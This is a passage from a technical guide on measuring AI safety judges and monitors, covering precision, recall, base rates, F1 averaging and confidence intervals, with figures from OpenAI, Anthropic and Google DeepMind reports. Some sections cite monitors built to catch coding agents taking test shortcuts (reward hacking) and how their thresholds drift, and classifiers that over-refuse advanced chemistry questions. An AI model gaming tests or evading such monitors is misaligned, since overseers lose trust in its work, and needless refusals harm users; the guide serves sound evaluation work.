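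A developer can limit overfitting to the test set by fixing the judge, the threshold and the main measure in writing before anyone sees a test score. If several finished judges remain, the developer can use one part of the test set to choose between them and another to score the chosen judge. Once the developer has read the judge's mistakes on test outputs and corrected them, the same test set can no longer give a fair score, even if nobody retrains on those records. When an evaluation log keeps growing, next month's outputs can serve as a new test set. The developer should publish the number of judges and settings tried on the test data alongside the result.

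### Restating precision for another base rate

Precision depends on how many unsafe outputs the test contains. Of N outputs, Nb are unsafe and the judge flags rNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are safe and it flags fN(1 − b) of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table keeps the running judge's recall at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 1.02%, and changes only the base rate.

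| Base rate | Unsafe per 10,000 | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 51 | 0.987 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 92 | 0.897 |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 100 | 0.615 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 101 | 0.442 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 102 | 0.073 |

Almost every flag the judge raises on a balanced test is correct, but in a service where one output in 1,000 is unsafe, it raises 13 false flags for every correct one. F1 falls along with precision (see the next section). Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require tests of malware detectors to use a realistic base rate.

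Precision measured on a balanced test has to be recalculated for the base rate that users expect. On the balanced test by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.80 and WildGuard 0.89. If 2% of outputs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, their precision would be 0.08 and 0.14.

If a report gives precision and the test's base rate but not the false positive rate, the odds form of the formula is more convenient:

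precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × b / (1 − b)

For the running judge, r / f is 78.4. At a base rate of 50%, the odds that a flag is correct are 78.4 to 1. At 2%, they are 78.4 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 1.6 to 1, which again gives a precision of 0.615. Converting precision from one base rate to another requires only the two base rates and the old precision, because r / f cancels.

Both formulas assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but they often change because the safe examples in a balanced test may be much harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study caught 91.4% of short attack prompts. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions chosen to resemble attacks, but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, precision is 1.3% using the rate for lookalike questions and 11.6% using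 the rate for ordinary prompts, so a precision figure adjusted to the right base rate can still be wrong by a factor of about nine if the test used the wrong kind of safe example.

### A set false positive rate on new data

A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on one dataset may give a different rate on another. Jiang and colleagues chose thresholds that produced 1% false positives on their main test set, then applied them to their two collections of runs whose prompts no longer encouraged shortcuts. In the collection with read-only tests, 37 of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut, compared with 593 of 3,040 in the collection with editable tests.

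The figures labelled "flag" in their tables are false positive rates, meaning the percentage of honest runs, not all runs, that were above the threshold. The last column below is calculated by averaging the two rates, weighted by the mix of honest runs in the main test set (61% with read-only tests and 39% with editable ones).

| What the monitor reads | Read-only tests | Editable tests | Average for the main test's mix |
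|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states during writing, averages and last tokens | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Internal states during writing, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Internal states on rereading the final files | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Internal states after a question about honesty | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The false positive rates differ from the intended 1% by factors of up to ten. On the main test set, the thresholds had evidently allowed a high rate for editable tests and a low one for read-only tests. Honest runs support this explanation, since their scores in the editable collection were almost the same as on the editable version of the task in the main test. The new prompts are probably not the main reason, because the rates average close to 1%. A single threshold for a mixed test can therefore hide large differences between its parts, and the false positive rate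 will change whenever the mix does.

The two collections also show why a false positive rate should be reported with the base rate. The monitor that reads the eight highest-scoring tokens caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts in the first collection and 82% of the 593 in the second. Its false positive rate was 30 times higher in the second collection, but its precision was about 87% in both because shortcuts were about 21 times as common in the second. The precision figure for the first collection is rough because it rests on about four false flags.

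Cunningham and colleagues report a similar shift on real traffic. They set two earlier Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. These are flag rates, since they include correct refusals. Both were below the target, and one was nearly twice the other. The threshold set on public conversations gave only a rough estimate of the refusal rate, so the company needed a trial on its own traffic to measure the actual rate.

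A threshold set on short inputs can produce much higher error rates on long ones. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe, which adds up the highest score that each of its 20 parts gives anywhere in the prompt, flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82.1% of long ones. The longer the prompt, the more likely each part is to give a high score somewhere in it. Another probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, since one harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

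### What to report

Readers can recalculate most measures if a report contains the following:

- the four counts, or the number of unsafe and safe test outputs with recall and the false positive rate;
- the threshold, the data used to set it and the rule for choosing it;
- the base rate in the test and the one expected in use, with precision for both;
- recall at a stated false positive rate, preferably one near the rate in use;
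- the same results for each category of harm, each tested model and each language.

The entry for the running judge could say that the developer used July's outputs to set a threshold of 0.6, aiming for at most 130 flags a month. The test covered 10,000 outputs from September and October, 200 of them unsafe. The judge caught 160 of the unsafe outputs and falsely flagged 100 safe ones, giving a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 1.02%. Its precision was 0.615 in the test and would be 0.073 in a service where 0.1% of outputs are unsafe. These figures are uncertain because the test included few unsafe outputs, so the entry also needs the intervals described in the section on sampling error.

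Reporting results by category and language matters because an average can hide a serious failure. The judge in the running example could have caught all 120 unsafe outputs in one category and only 40 of 80 in another. Llama Guard 4 had much lower recall outside English, and an average weighted towards English would have hidden most of that gap.

False positives need the same treatment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder collection written by specialists. Cunningham and colleagues report that the same generation refused 0.38% of production traffic. A chemist asking advanced questions could therefore have been refused much more often than the overall rate suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the false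 positives mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, because larger classifiers made fewer of them at the same level of robustness to attacks.

### Figures published by three laboratories

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent reports precision and recall for two judges that work in sequence. A topical classifier finds conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks them for dangerous help. The table compares the card's results with the main results of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind papers.

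| Item | OpenAI | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.960 for the topical classifier, 0.838 for the reasoning model | Attack success rates instead | Share missed for five kinds of attack |
| Precision | 0.737 and 0.647 | No | No |
| False positives | No rate | Share of production traffic refused | Rates for four kinds of harmless prompt |
| Counts | No | For attacks, not for production traffic | Dataset sizes and error rates |
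| How the threshold was set | Topical classifier only | Share of WildChat refused, for the earlier systems | Weighted error on validation data |
| Base rate in use | No | No | No |
| Breakdown | None | By system, for one area of harm | By type of prompt, for one area of harm |

Of the three, only OpenAI's card reports precision, but readers can infer little from its two figures about how often the system wrongly blocks an answer. The topical classifier is meant to detect biology, dangerous or not, so its precision of 0.737 means that 26% of the conversations it passes on are unrelated to biology. OpenAI tested it on data that resembled production traffic and was labeled by a model, and chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95. The card doesn't mention using separate data to choose the threshold and to measure the result, so the reported recall of 0.960 may be slightly too high.

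OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of examples, including borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. Experts labelled every example. The precision of 0.647 can't be converted to a figure for real traffic because the card doesn't give the test's base rate. If half the examples were dangerous, the false positive rate was 46%, and if a tenth were, it was 5%. Either rate would probably be lower on ordinary conversations. In its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on a test of the model itself, built from difficult production conversations, don't represent average traffic.

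Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. The rate is good evidence of how rarely the system would interrupt users, but it doesn't show how many of the refusals would have been justified. Precision is the share of exchanges that are both harmful and refused, divided by the share refused, so it can't exceed b / 0.0005, where b is the share of exchanges that are harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, precision could be at most 20%, and if one in 100,000 were, at most 2%.

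Anthropic assesses recall by paying people to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. This is a useful test of resistance to determined attackers, but it isn't a miss rate, because most attempts may never have produced a harmful answer for the system to catch.

Recall on real traffic remains unknown in all three cases, partly because misses are too rare to find easily. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe and the judge catches 80% of them, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged outputs, on average, to find a single miss. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the share of misbehaviour that a monitor of its internal coding agents misses in open-ended real use, and says it needs more targeted tests, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand.

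Precision on real traffic takes much less work to measure than recall, because reviewers only have to read the flagged exchanges. At Anthropic's refusal rate, a million exchanges produce about 500 flags, few enough for a small team to label.

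## What F1 shows, what it hides and how to average it

To rank several judges, an evaluator needs one number for each and usually chooses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The measure comes from research on document search. In the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, van Rijsbergen (1979) compared the set of documents relevant to a query with the set the system retrieved. He divided the number of documents that belong to only one set by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

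For a judge, the two sets are the unsafe outputs and the flagged outputs, which number 200 and 260 in the running example. The judge missed 40 unsafe outputs and flagged 100 safe ones, so 140 outputs are in only one of the sets. Dividing by the sum of the set sizes gives 140 / (200 + 260) = 0.304, and F1 is one minus this, or 0.696.

Van Rijsbergen also derived the measure from assumptions about what users want. One assumption is that returns diminish, so a user might give up one point of precision for one point of recall but refuse to make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits this assumption because adding a point to the lower of the two raises it more than adding a point to the higher. The judge in the running example has a precision of 0.615 and a recall of 0.80, and one more point of precision would raise its F1 as much as 1.7 more points of recall would. These assumptions make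 the harmonic mean a reasonable choice, but van Rijsbergen points out that they don't lead to a unique measure.

### Giving misses more weight

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The weighted form, F-beta, has a parameter β for the importance of recall relative to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In terms of the four counts, this is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

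In the denominator of Fβ, each miss counts four times as much as a false flag when β = 2, and a quarter as much when β = 0.5. Van Rijsbergen defined β by the point at which a user would accept a small loss in precision or recall for an equal gain in the other. He writes in his chapter that precision is then β times recall, but under his formula recall is β times precision.

The table compares the running judge with two invented judges on the same 10,000 outputs.

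| | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judge | 120 | 80 | 25 | 0.828 | 0.60 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.635 |
| Running judge | 160 | 40 | 100 | 0.615 | 0.80 | 0.645 | 0.696 | 0.755 |
| Looser judge | 200 | 0 | 175 | 0.533 | 1.00 | 0.588 | 0.696 | 0.851 |

All three judges have the same F1, although one misses 80 unsafe outputs and another misses none. F2 ranks the judge that misses none first, and F0.5 ranks it last.

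The choice of β also affects the threshold. These are the results for the July validation set from the previous section.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.598 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.730 | 0.792 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.552 | 0.722 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.320 | 0.533 |

A developer would choose a threshold of 0.8 to maximise F1 and 0.6 to maximise F2. The 0.6 threshold was also best when a miss was as bad as 10 false flags. Lowering the threshold raises F1 only if the fraction of new flags that are correct is more than half the current F1. Going from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 40 flags, of which 12 (30%) are correct. F1 falls because 0.30 is less than 0.379, half the F1 of 0.758 at the 0.8 threshold.

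F1 gives a miss more weight than a false flag, and the difference grows as the judge's F1 falls. Turning one miss into a catch raises F1 by about (2 / F1 − 1) times as much as removing one false flag. This ratio is 1.9 for the judge in the running example, 5.7 for a judge with an F1 of 0.3 and 1.2 for one with an F1 of 0.9. Few developers would choose a weighting that changes with the judge's F1.

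### What one value of F1 can tell a reader

An F1 of 0.696 still rules out a good deal. Neither precision nor recall can be lower than

F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.696 / 1.304 = 0.533

The looser judge has exactly this precision. The same quantity equals TP / (TP + FP + FN), or 160 / 300 for the running judge. It is the share of correct flags among all outputs that are unsafe, flagged or both. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021) propose it in *F* as a more interpretable replacement for F1 and call it F-star. It always ranks judges in the same order as F1, so it has the same blind spots.

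Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that F1 is unsuitable for most purposes, partly because it has no natural denominator. Recall is a share of the unsafe outputs and precision is a share of the flags. F1 divides the 160 correct flags by 230, which is the average of 200 unsafe outputs and 260 flags but not the size of any actual group of outputs.

Powers also objects that F1 leaves out true negatives. This hardly matters in document search, where users rarely care how many irrelevant documents the system left out. But a company that blocks flagged answers cares about the safe answers its judge lets through, since these are most of its service.

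Because of this omission, F1 changes if the evaluator makes "safe" the positive class. The judge in the running example correctly passes 9,700 safe outputs, wrongly passes 40 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 100 safe ones, so its F1 for the safe class is 19,400 / 19,540 = 0.993. A judge that never flags anything would score 0.990 on the same outputs. In Powers's example from language processing, the word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always calls it a noun has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95 for nouns. Its F1 for verbs is 0. Powers reports that developers of such programs often raised their scores by replacing analysis with guesses like this.

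### F1 at different base rates

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The table compares the running judge, with its recall fixed at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 1.02%, with a judge that flags every output.

| Base rate | F1, running judge | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.884 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.846 | 0.182 |
| 2% | 0.696 | 0.039 |
| 0.1% | 0.133 | 0.002 |

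An F1 of 0.65 would be poor on a balanced test, where flagging every output scores higher, but good on a test where one output in 100 is unsafe. Readers therefore need the base rate to judge the score.

False positives also lower F1 more when unsafe outputs are rare. If the false positive rate of the judge in the running example rose from 1% to 5%, its F1 would fall by about 2 points on a balanced test and by 33 points at a base rate of 1%.

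Van Rijsbergen warned that when two systems search different collections, his measures can show which one satisfies its users more, but not which is better at finding relevant documents, because one collection may contain a larger share of them. Similarly, a judge's F1 at the base rate of real use fairly describes what users will get, but F1 is a poor way to compare judges that different teams tested on different data.

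### Micro, macro and weighted F1

An "F1" reported without further explanation may be the F1 for the unsafe class or one of several averages over both classes. The table shows these scores for the judge in the running example and for a judge that never flags anything.

| Measure | Running judge | Never flags |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the unsafe class | 0.696 | 0 |
| F1 for the safe class | 0.993 | 0.990 |
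| Macro F1, as the mean of the two F1s | 0.844 | 0.495 |
| Macro F1, from mean precision and mean recall | 0.848 | 0.495 |
| Weighted F1, the mean weighted by class size | 0.987 | 0.970 |
| Micro F1, from the pooled counts of both classes | 0.986 | 0.980 |

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when every output belongs to exactly one class. With two classes, every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so pooling the counts across classes makes precision, recall and accuracy equal. Micro F1 over safe and unsafe outputs is therefore just as misleading as accuracy.

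Weighted F1 is nearly as uninformative here, since 98% of the weight goes to the safe class. Opitz also proves that it can fall when a classifier gets more answers right. Suppose we add 100 unsafe outputs to the test set and the judge in the running example flags them all. Its F1 for the unsafe class rises from 0.696 to 0.788, but its weighted F1 falls from 0.9869 to 0.9867, because the added outputs give more weight to the unsafe class, which has the lower F1.

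The two versions of macro F1 are close in this example, but they can differ by up to 0.5. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in the literature under the same name. In one of their numerical cases, restated here as a safety test, a judge flags all 100 unsafe outputs and also 10,000 of 10,100 safe ones. Its F1 is 0.0196 for each class, so the mean is also 0.0196.

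The other formula averages precision and recall across the classes, then calculates F1 from those two averages. Precision is 0.0099 for the unsafe class and 1 for the safe class. Recall is 1 for the unsafe class and 0.0099 for the safe class. Both averages are 0.505, so the macro F1 is also 0.505, even though the judge flags nearly everything. Opitz and Burst show that the two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. They recommend the mean of the class F1s and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

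Researchers often justify macro F1, the mean of the class F1s, by saying that their classes are imbalanced. Opitz collected examples of this reasoning and finds it unclear, because macro F1 weights the classes equally but still depends on how common they are. The running judge's macro F1 would be 0.894 at a base rate of 50% and 0.564 at 0.1%. Its macro recall, the mean of the two recalls, would be (0.80 + 0.990) / 2 = 0.895 at any base rate, provided the error rates stay the same.

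That stability makes macro recall useful for comparing judges across tests, but it doesn't measure precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, the judge would still have a macro recall of 0.895, even though 93% of its flags would be wrong.

### Averaging over parts of a test

Evaluators also have to combine results from several parts of a dataset, such as cross-validation folds. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz trained a text classifier on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, and tested it on four folds.

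| Fold | Positives | Caught | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

The four F1s average 69%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives 73%. Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and 1 miss, for an F1 of 58%.

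Forman and Scholz compared the methods by simulating a million ten-fold cross-validations of a classifier with a known F1 of 80%. Only computing F1 from the pooled counts gave an almost unbiased result. Averaging the folds' F1s tended to give too low a figure, because a single unlucky fold can have a very low F1, although in the four-fold example it gave a higher figure than pooling. With 5% positives, averaging precision and recall before computing F1 gave a figure slightly more than 1% too high.

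Folds in which the classifier flags nothing cause the largest disagreements, because precision is then undefined. In another of their examples, the pooled F1 was 77%, while the average F1 across folds was 67% when the software counted the fold with nothing flagged as zero and 89% when it skipped that fold. Evaluators may not know which of these their software does.

The averaging method matters little for the running example's two test months. F1 was 0.745 in September and 0.646 in October. The average of the two is 0.695, and the pooled counts give 0.696. Each month had 100 unsafe outputs, enough to avoid extreme F1 values. A developer who split the same test into 50 categories with four unsafe outputs each would need to pool the counts.

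Forman and Scholz recommend averaging AUC over the folds, because merging scores from separately trained classifiers can make a good ranking look bad. This may have happened in Fomin's leave-one-out test. In one of Forman and Scholz's examples, the four AUCs averaged 92%, but the AUC of the merged scores was 80%.

### A comparison of guardrails by average F1

Pooling suits parts that belong to one test. If they are different datasets, the largest one dominates the pooled counts, and an evaluator may prefer to average the datasets' F1 scores. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 over three equally weighted public datasets. The company made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those tested, and says it did the analysis independently. It scored only users' prompts, so the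 results don't show how well the models judge outputs.

The datasets have different base rates. About 7% of ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts are toxic, while 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe. The third dataset, WildGuardTest, has 1,699 prompts. The table shows the F1 of a hypothetical judge that catches 90% of unsafe prompts, at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest |
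|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.81 |

XSTest includes safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, to expose judges that flag too much. Yet a judge that wrongly flags a quarter of these prompts can still have an F1 of 0.81. The average F1 is much more sensitive to false positives on ToxicChat, a set of ordinary user prompts, than to those on XSTest. The false positive rate is a better measure of how a judge handles XSTest's safe prompts.

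Artificial Analysis charts recall and specificity beside the average F1 and gives separate results for each dataset. It explains that the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the product. The average F1 is reasonable for shortening a list of candidates, but a small lead in it is a weak reason to choose one model over another.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which evaluates 14 models on 79,331 samples, instead treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm. Many developers would agree, but F2 reflects that priority better than recall alone, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall.

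### Counting an answer only if every policy is right

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models internally with a stricter measure, which it calls multi-policy accuracy. It gave each model several written policies at once and counted the model's answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. OpenAI also reported F1 on ToxicChat and on a moderation dataset it had released in 2022.

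| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The gap between a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% and an F1 of 82.9% may come mostly from the way OpenAI counted. If a model is right about each policy with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it is right about all *k* policies at once with probability *a* to the power *k*. A multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% would then correspond to 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, and 93% if there were ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If errors tend to fall on the same texts, the true accuracy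 per policy would be lower than these estimates.

The strict count also magnifies differences between models. The larger safeguard model leads gpt-oss-120b, the general model it came from, by 13.8 points on this count. Under the same assumptions with ten policies, that would be a lead of 3.2 points per policy, similar to its F1 leads of 2.5 and 2.6 points.

Multi-policy accuracy suits a system that acts on the complete set of labels, for example by sending each violation to a different team. It is less useful for a judge that only has to decide whether to block an answer, since one wrong category makes the whole prediction count as wrong. It also doesn't separate misses from false flags. A model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy equal to the share of texts that violate no policy. OpenAI doesn't report that share, so readers can't compare the 46.3% with this baseline.

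The F1 scores on ToxicChat are hard to compare with results published elsewhere. OpenAI gave its models a short policy adapted from its internal rules, while Artificial Analysis wrote its own broad policy for the same safeguard models, so a difference between their results could come from the policy wording.

### When F1 is a fair summary

When unsafe outputs are rare, F1 has an advantage over accuracy and recall, because it gives a low score both to a judge that flags nothing and to one that flags everything. Even Powers accepts that F1 is not unreasonable for someone interested in only one class. People who use a judge to search a log for unsafe outputs are in roughly that position, because they read only the outputs it flags.

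The comparison is fair if all the judges are scored on the same test set, with the same labels and base rate. If that base rate differs from the one expected in use, the evaluator should recalculate F1 for the expected rate, since a change in base rate can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test, above the running judge's 0.884. At a base rate of 2%, its F1 falls to 0.43, below the running judge's 0.696.

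Each judge also needs a threshold that its developer fixed before the test, so the report should not give the best F1 over a range of thresholds. Neves and colleagues reported that best F1 for GuardNet and its rivals.

Reports should always give precision and recall beside F1, because only they distinguish the stricter, running and looser judges. If the judge blocks answers automatically, the report should add the false positive rate, which can't be worked out from F1 alone. A developer who can estimate how many false flags are as bad as one miss should compare judges by their weighted total of errors, and has little need for F1.

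## Sampling error and corrected rates

The judge in the running example caught 160 of 200 unsafe outputs, but on another 200 from the same source it might catch 150 or 170. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

### Why recall depends on the number of unsafe outputs

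For a simple share such as recall, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the measured share is p̂ and its denominator is n, the interval contains every true share p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The denominator for recall is the number of unsafe outputs, not the size of the test set.

| Measure | Count | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 160 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
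| Precision | 160 of 260 | 0.615 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 9,800 | 1.02% | 0.84% to 1.24% |
| Recall with a fifth as many unsafe outputs | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 |

Adding 90,000 safe outputs to the test would narrow the interval for the false positive rate but leave the one for recall unchanged. A balanced test of 400 outputs would measure recall as precisely as this test of 10,000. A developer needs about 250 unsafe outputs to measure a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05, and about 1,500 to measure it to within 0.02. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 250 by random sampling requires labelling about 250,000 outputs.

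A more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n), works badly when p̂ is near 0 or 1. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard caught 49 of 50 unsafe outputs. The familiar formula gives a range of 0.94 to 1.02 for this recall, while the Wilson interval is 0.90 to 1.00. If WildGuard had caught all 50, the familiar formula would have given a range of zero width, as if the recall were certain, while the Wilson interval would have been 0.93 to 1.

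F1 is not a simple share, but it can be calculated from one. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, put a Wilson interval on F-star, the share TP / (TP + FP + FN) from the previous section, and convert both ends with

F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

For the judge in the running example, F-star is 160 / 300 = 0.533, with an interval of 0.477 to 0.589. The F1 of 0.696 therefore has an interval of 0.65 to 0.74. In the paper's example, a classifier that detects suggestions in forum posts had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its F1 was 0.740, with an interval of 0.669 to 0.801.

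Lam and colleagues checked the method on a million simulated tests for each of 18 combinations of test size and classifier. In small tests, the range from the familiar formula contained the true F1 too rarely, and another standard method gave ranges that were wider than necessary. All the methods did about equally well in large tests. At least half of the items in these simulations were positive, so even a test of 100 items contained many positives. When unsafe outputs are rare, the size that matters is TP + FP + FN. For a log of 10,000 outputs with three unsafe outputs and five false flags, that size is only eight.

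### Comparing two judges

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare judges tested on the same outputs. Suppose a second judge catches 170 of the 200 unsafe outputs, including 156 that the first judge also caught. The second judge caught 14 that the first missed, and the first caught 4 that the second missed. Only these 18 outputs distinguish the judges, and an interval based on them puts the difference in recall, 0.05, between about 0.01 and 0.09. If the two recalls came from different outputs, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.12, and the first judge could easily be the better one.

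The running judge's measured recall fell from 0.86 in September to 0.74 in October, but the two months used different outputs, so this method doesn't apply. The interval for the fall is about 0.01 to 0.23. Recall probably declined, but the decline could have been very small.

### Resampling whole groups

These formulas assume that each output is independent evidence. Suppose the 200 unsafe outputs are answers to 40 prompts, five per prompt, and the judge gives all five the same verdict. The test then contains only 40 independent results, 32 of them correct, and the interval for recall is 0.65 to 0.90 instead of 0.74 to 0.85.

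Usually the verdicts within a group agree only partly. If every group has m outputs and the correlation between two verdicts in a group is ρ, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 outputs are worth about 67, and the interval is 0.69 to 0.88.

Real groups vary in size, so it's easier to resample them by computer, a method known as the bootstrap:

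1. Put related records into groups, using the same rules as for a grouped split.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some groups will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Keep every record in each drawn group, including the safe ones, and calculate recall, precision and F1.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each measure.

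Resampling single outputs instead of groups would treat five answers to one prompt as independent and make the range too narrow. For a comparison of two judges, each draw should include both judges' verdicts on the same records.

The bootstrap can't make up for having very few groups. In *HACKTRACE*, three programming problems accounted for 80% of the 333 successful cheating runs with editable tests. If a monitor gave every run on a problem the same verdict, its recall over all 333 runs would be no more certain than recall measured on five independent runs.

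### Estimating recall from partial labels

Labelling every output in a log takes a lot of work, so people often read only the flagged ones. In the running example, this would give the judge's precision but not its recall, because the unsafe outputs it missed are all among the 9,740 unread outputs.

A random sample of the unflagged outputs can be used to estimate the number of misses, meaning unsafe outputs that the classifier did not flag. Suppose people read 500 unflagged outputs and find 2 that are unsafe. The estimate is then 2 / 500 × 9,740 ≈ 39 misses, which gives a recall of 160 / (160 + 39) ≈ 0.80. But the 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 500 runs from 0.11% to 1.45%, or between 11 and 141 misses, so recall could be from about 0.53 to 0.94.

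A smaller sample of unflagged outputs is more likely to contain no misses, which makes the estimated recall 1. If the log contains 40 misses, a random sample of 500 unflagged outputs will include none of them about 12% of the time, and a random sample of 100 will include none about 66% of the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches for documents in lawsuits. He points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to take a small sample, because it is less likely to include documents they missed.

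The recall estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 0.25. Evaluators who read 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 that were not retrieved would estimate recall at 0.31 on average.

Webber compared nine ways of calculating confidence intervals for recall. In simulations modelled on legal searches, 95% intervals from a standard method based on the normal distribution contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search with an estimated recall of 0.778, that method gave an interval of 0.485 to 1.070. The method he recommends simulates plausible numbers of relevant documents in the retrieved and unretrieved parts, calculates recall for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. It gave 0.451 to 0.928 for the same search, and its intervals contained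 the true recall 95% of the time in the simulations. For the 2 misses in 500, it gives about 0.57 to 0.95, close to the Wilson interval.

If people can't read all the flagged outputs, they have to divide their time between flagged and unflagged ones. Webber found that putting 20% of the labels on retrieved items (here, the flagged outputs) and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in a range of cases. This split makes the precision estimate less certain, because it depends entirely on the labels for retrieved items.

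### Sampling by score band

The judge's scores can help locate the unsafe outputs it missed. In the July validation data, 12 of the 16 unsafe outputs below the threshold of 0.6 scored at least 0.2. If the test outputs follow the same pattern, about three quarters of the missed unsafe outputs in the test set will also score at least 0.2.

| Score | Unflagged outputs | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 740 | 30 |
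| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 10 |

People could read all 740 outputs in the upper band and a random 2,000 from the lower band. They would find all 30 misses in the upper band and typically 2 in the lower-band sample, which scales up to an estimated 9 in the whole lower band. The estimated recall is again 0.80, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.83. If they instead read a random 2,740 of all the unflagged outputs, they would typically find 11 misses, and the interval would be 0.70 to 0.88, more than 1.5 times as wide.

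With only 500 labels, score bands would hardly help. Even if 340 of the labels went to the lower band and none revealed a miss, the band could still contain about 100 misses, because a small sample can't rule out rare misses in a large band, however low the scores are.

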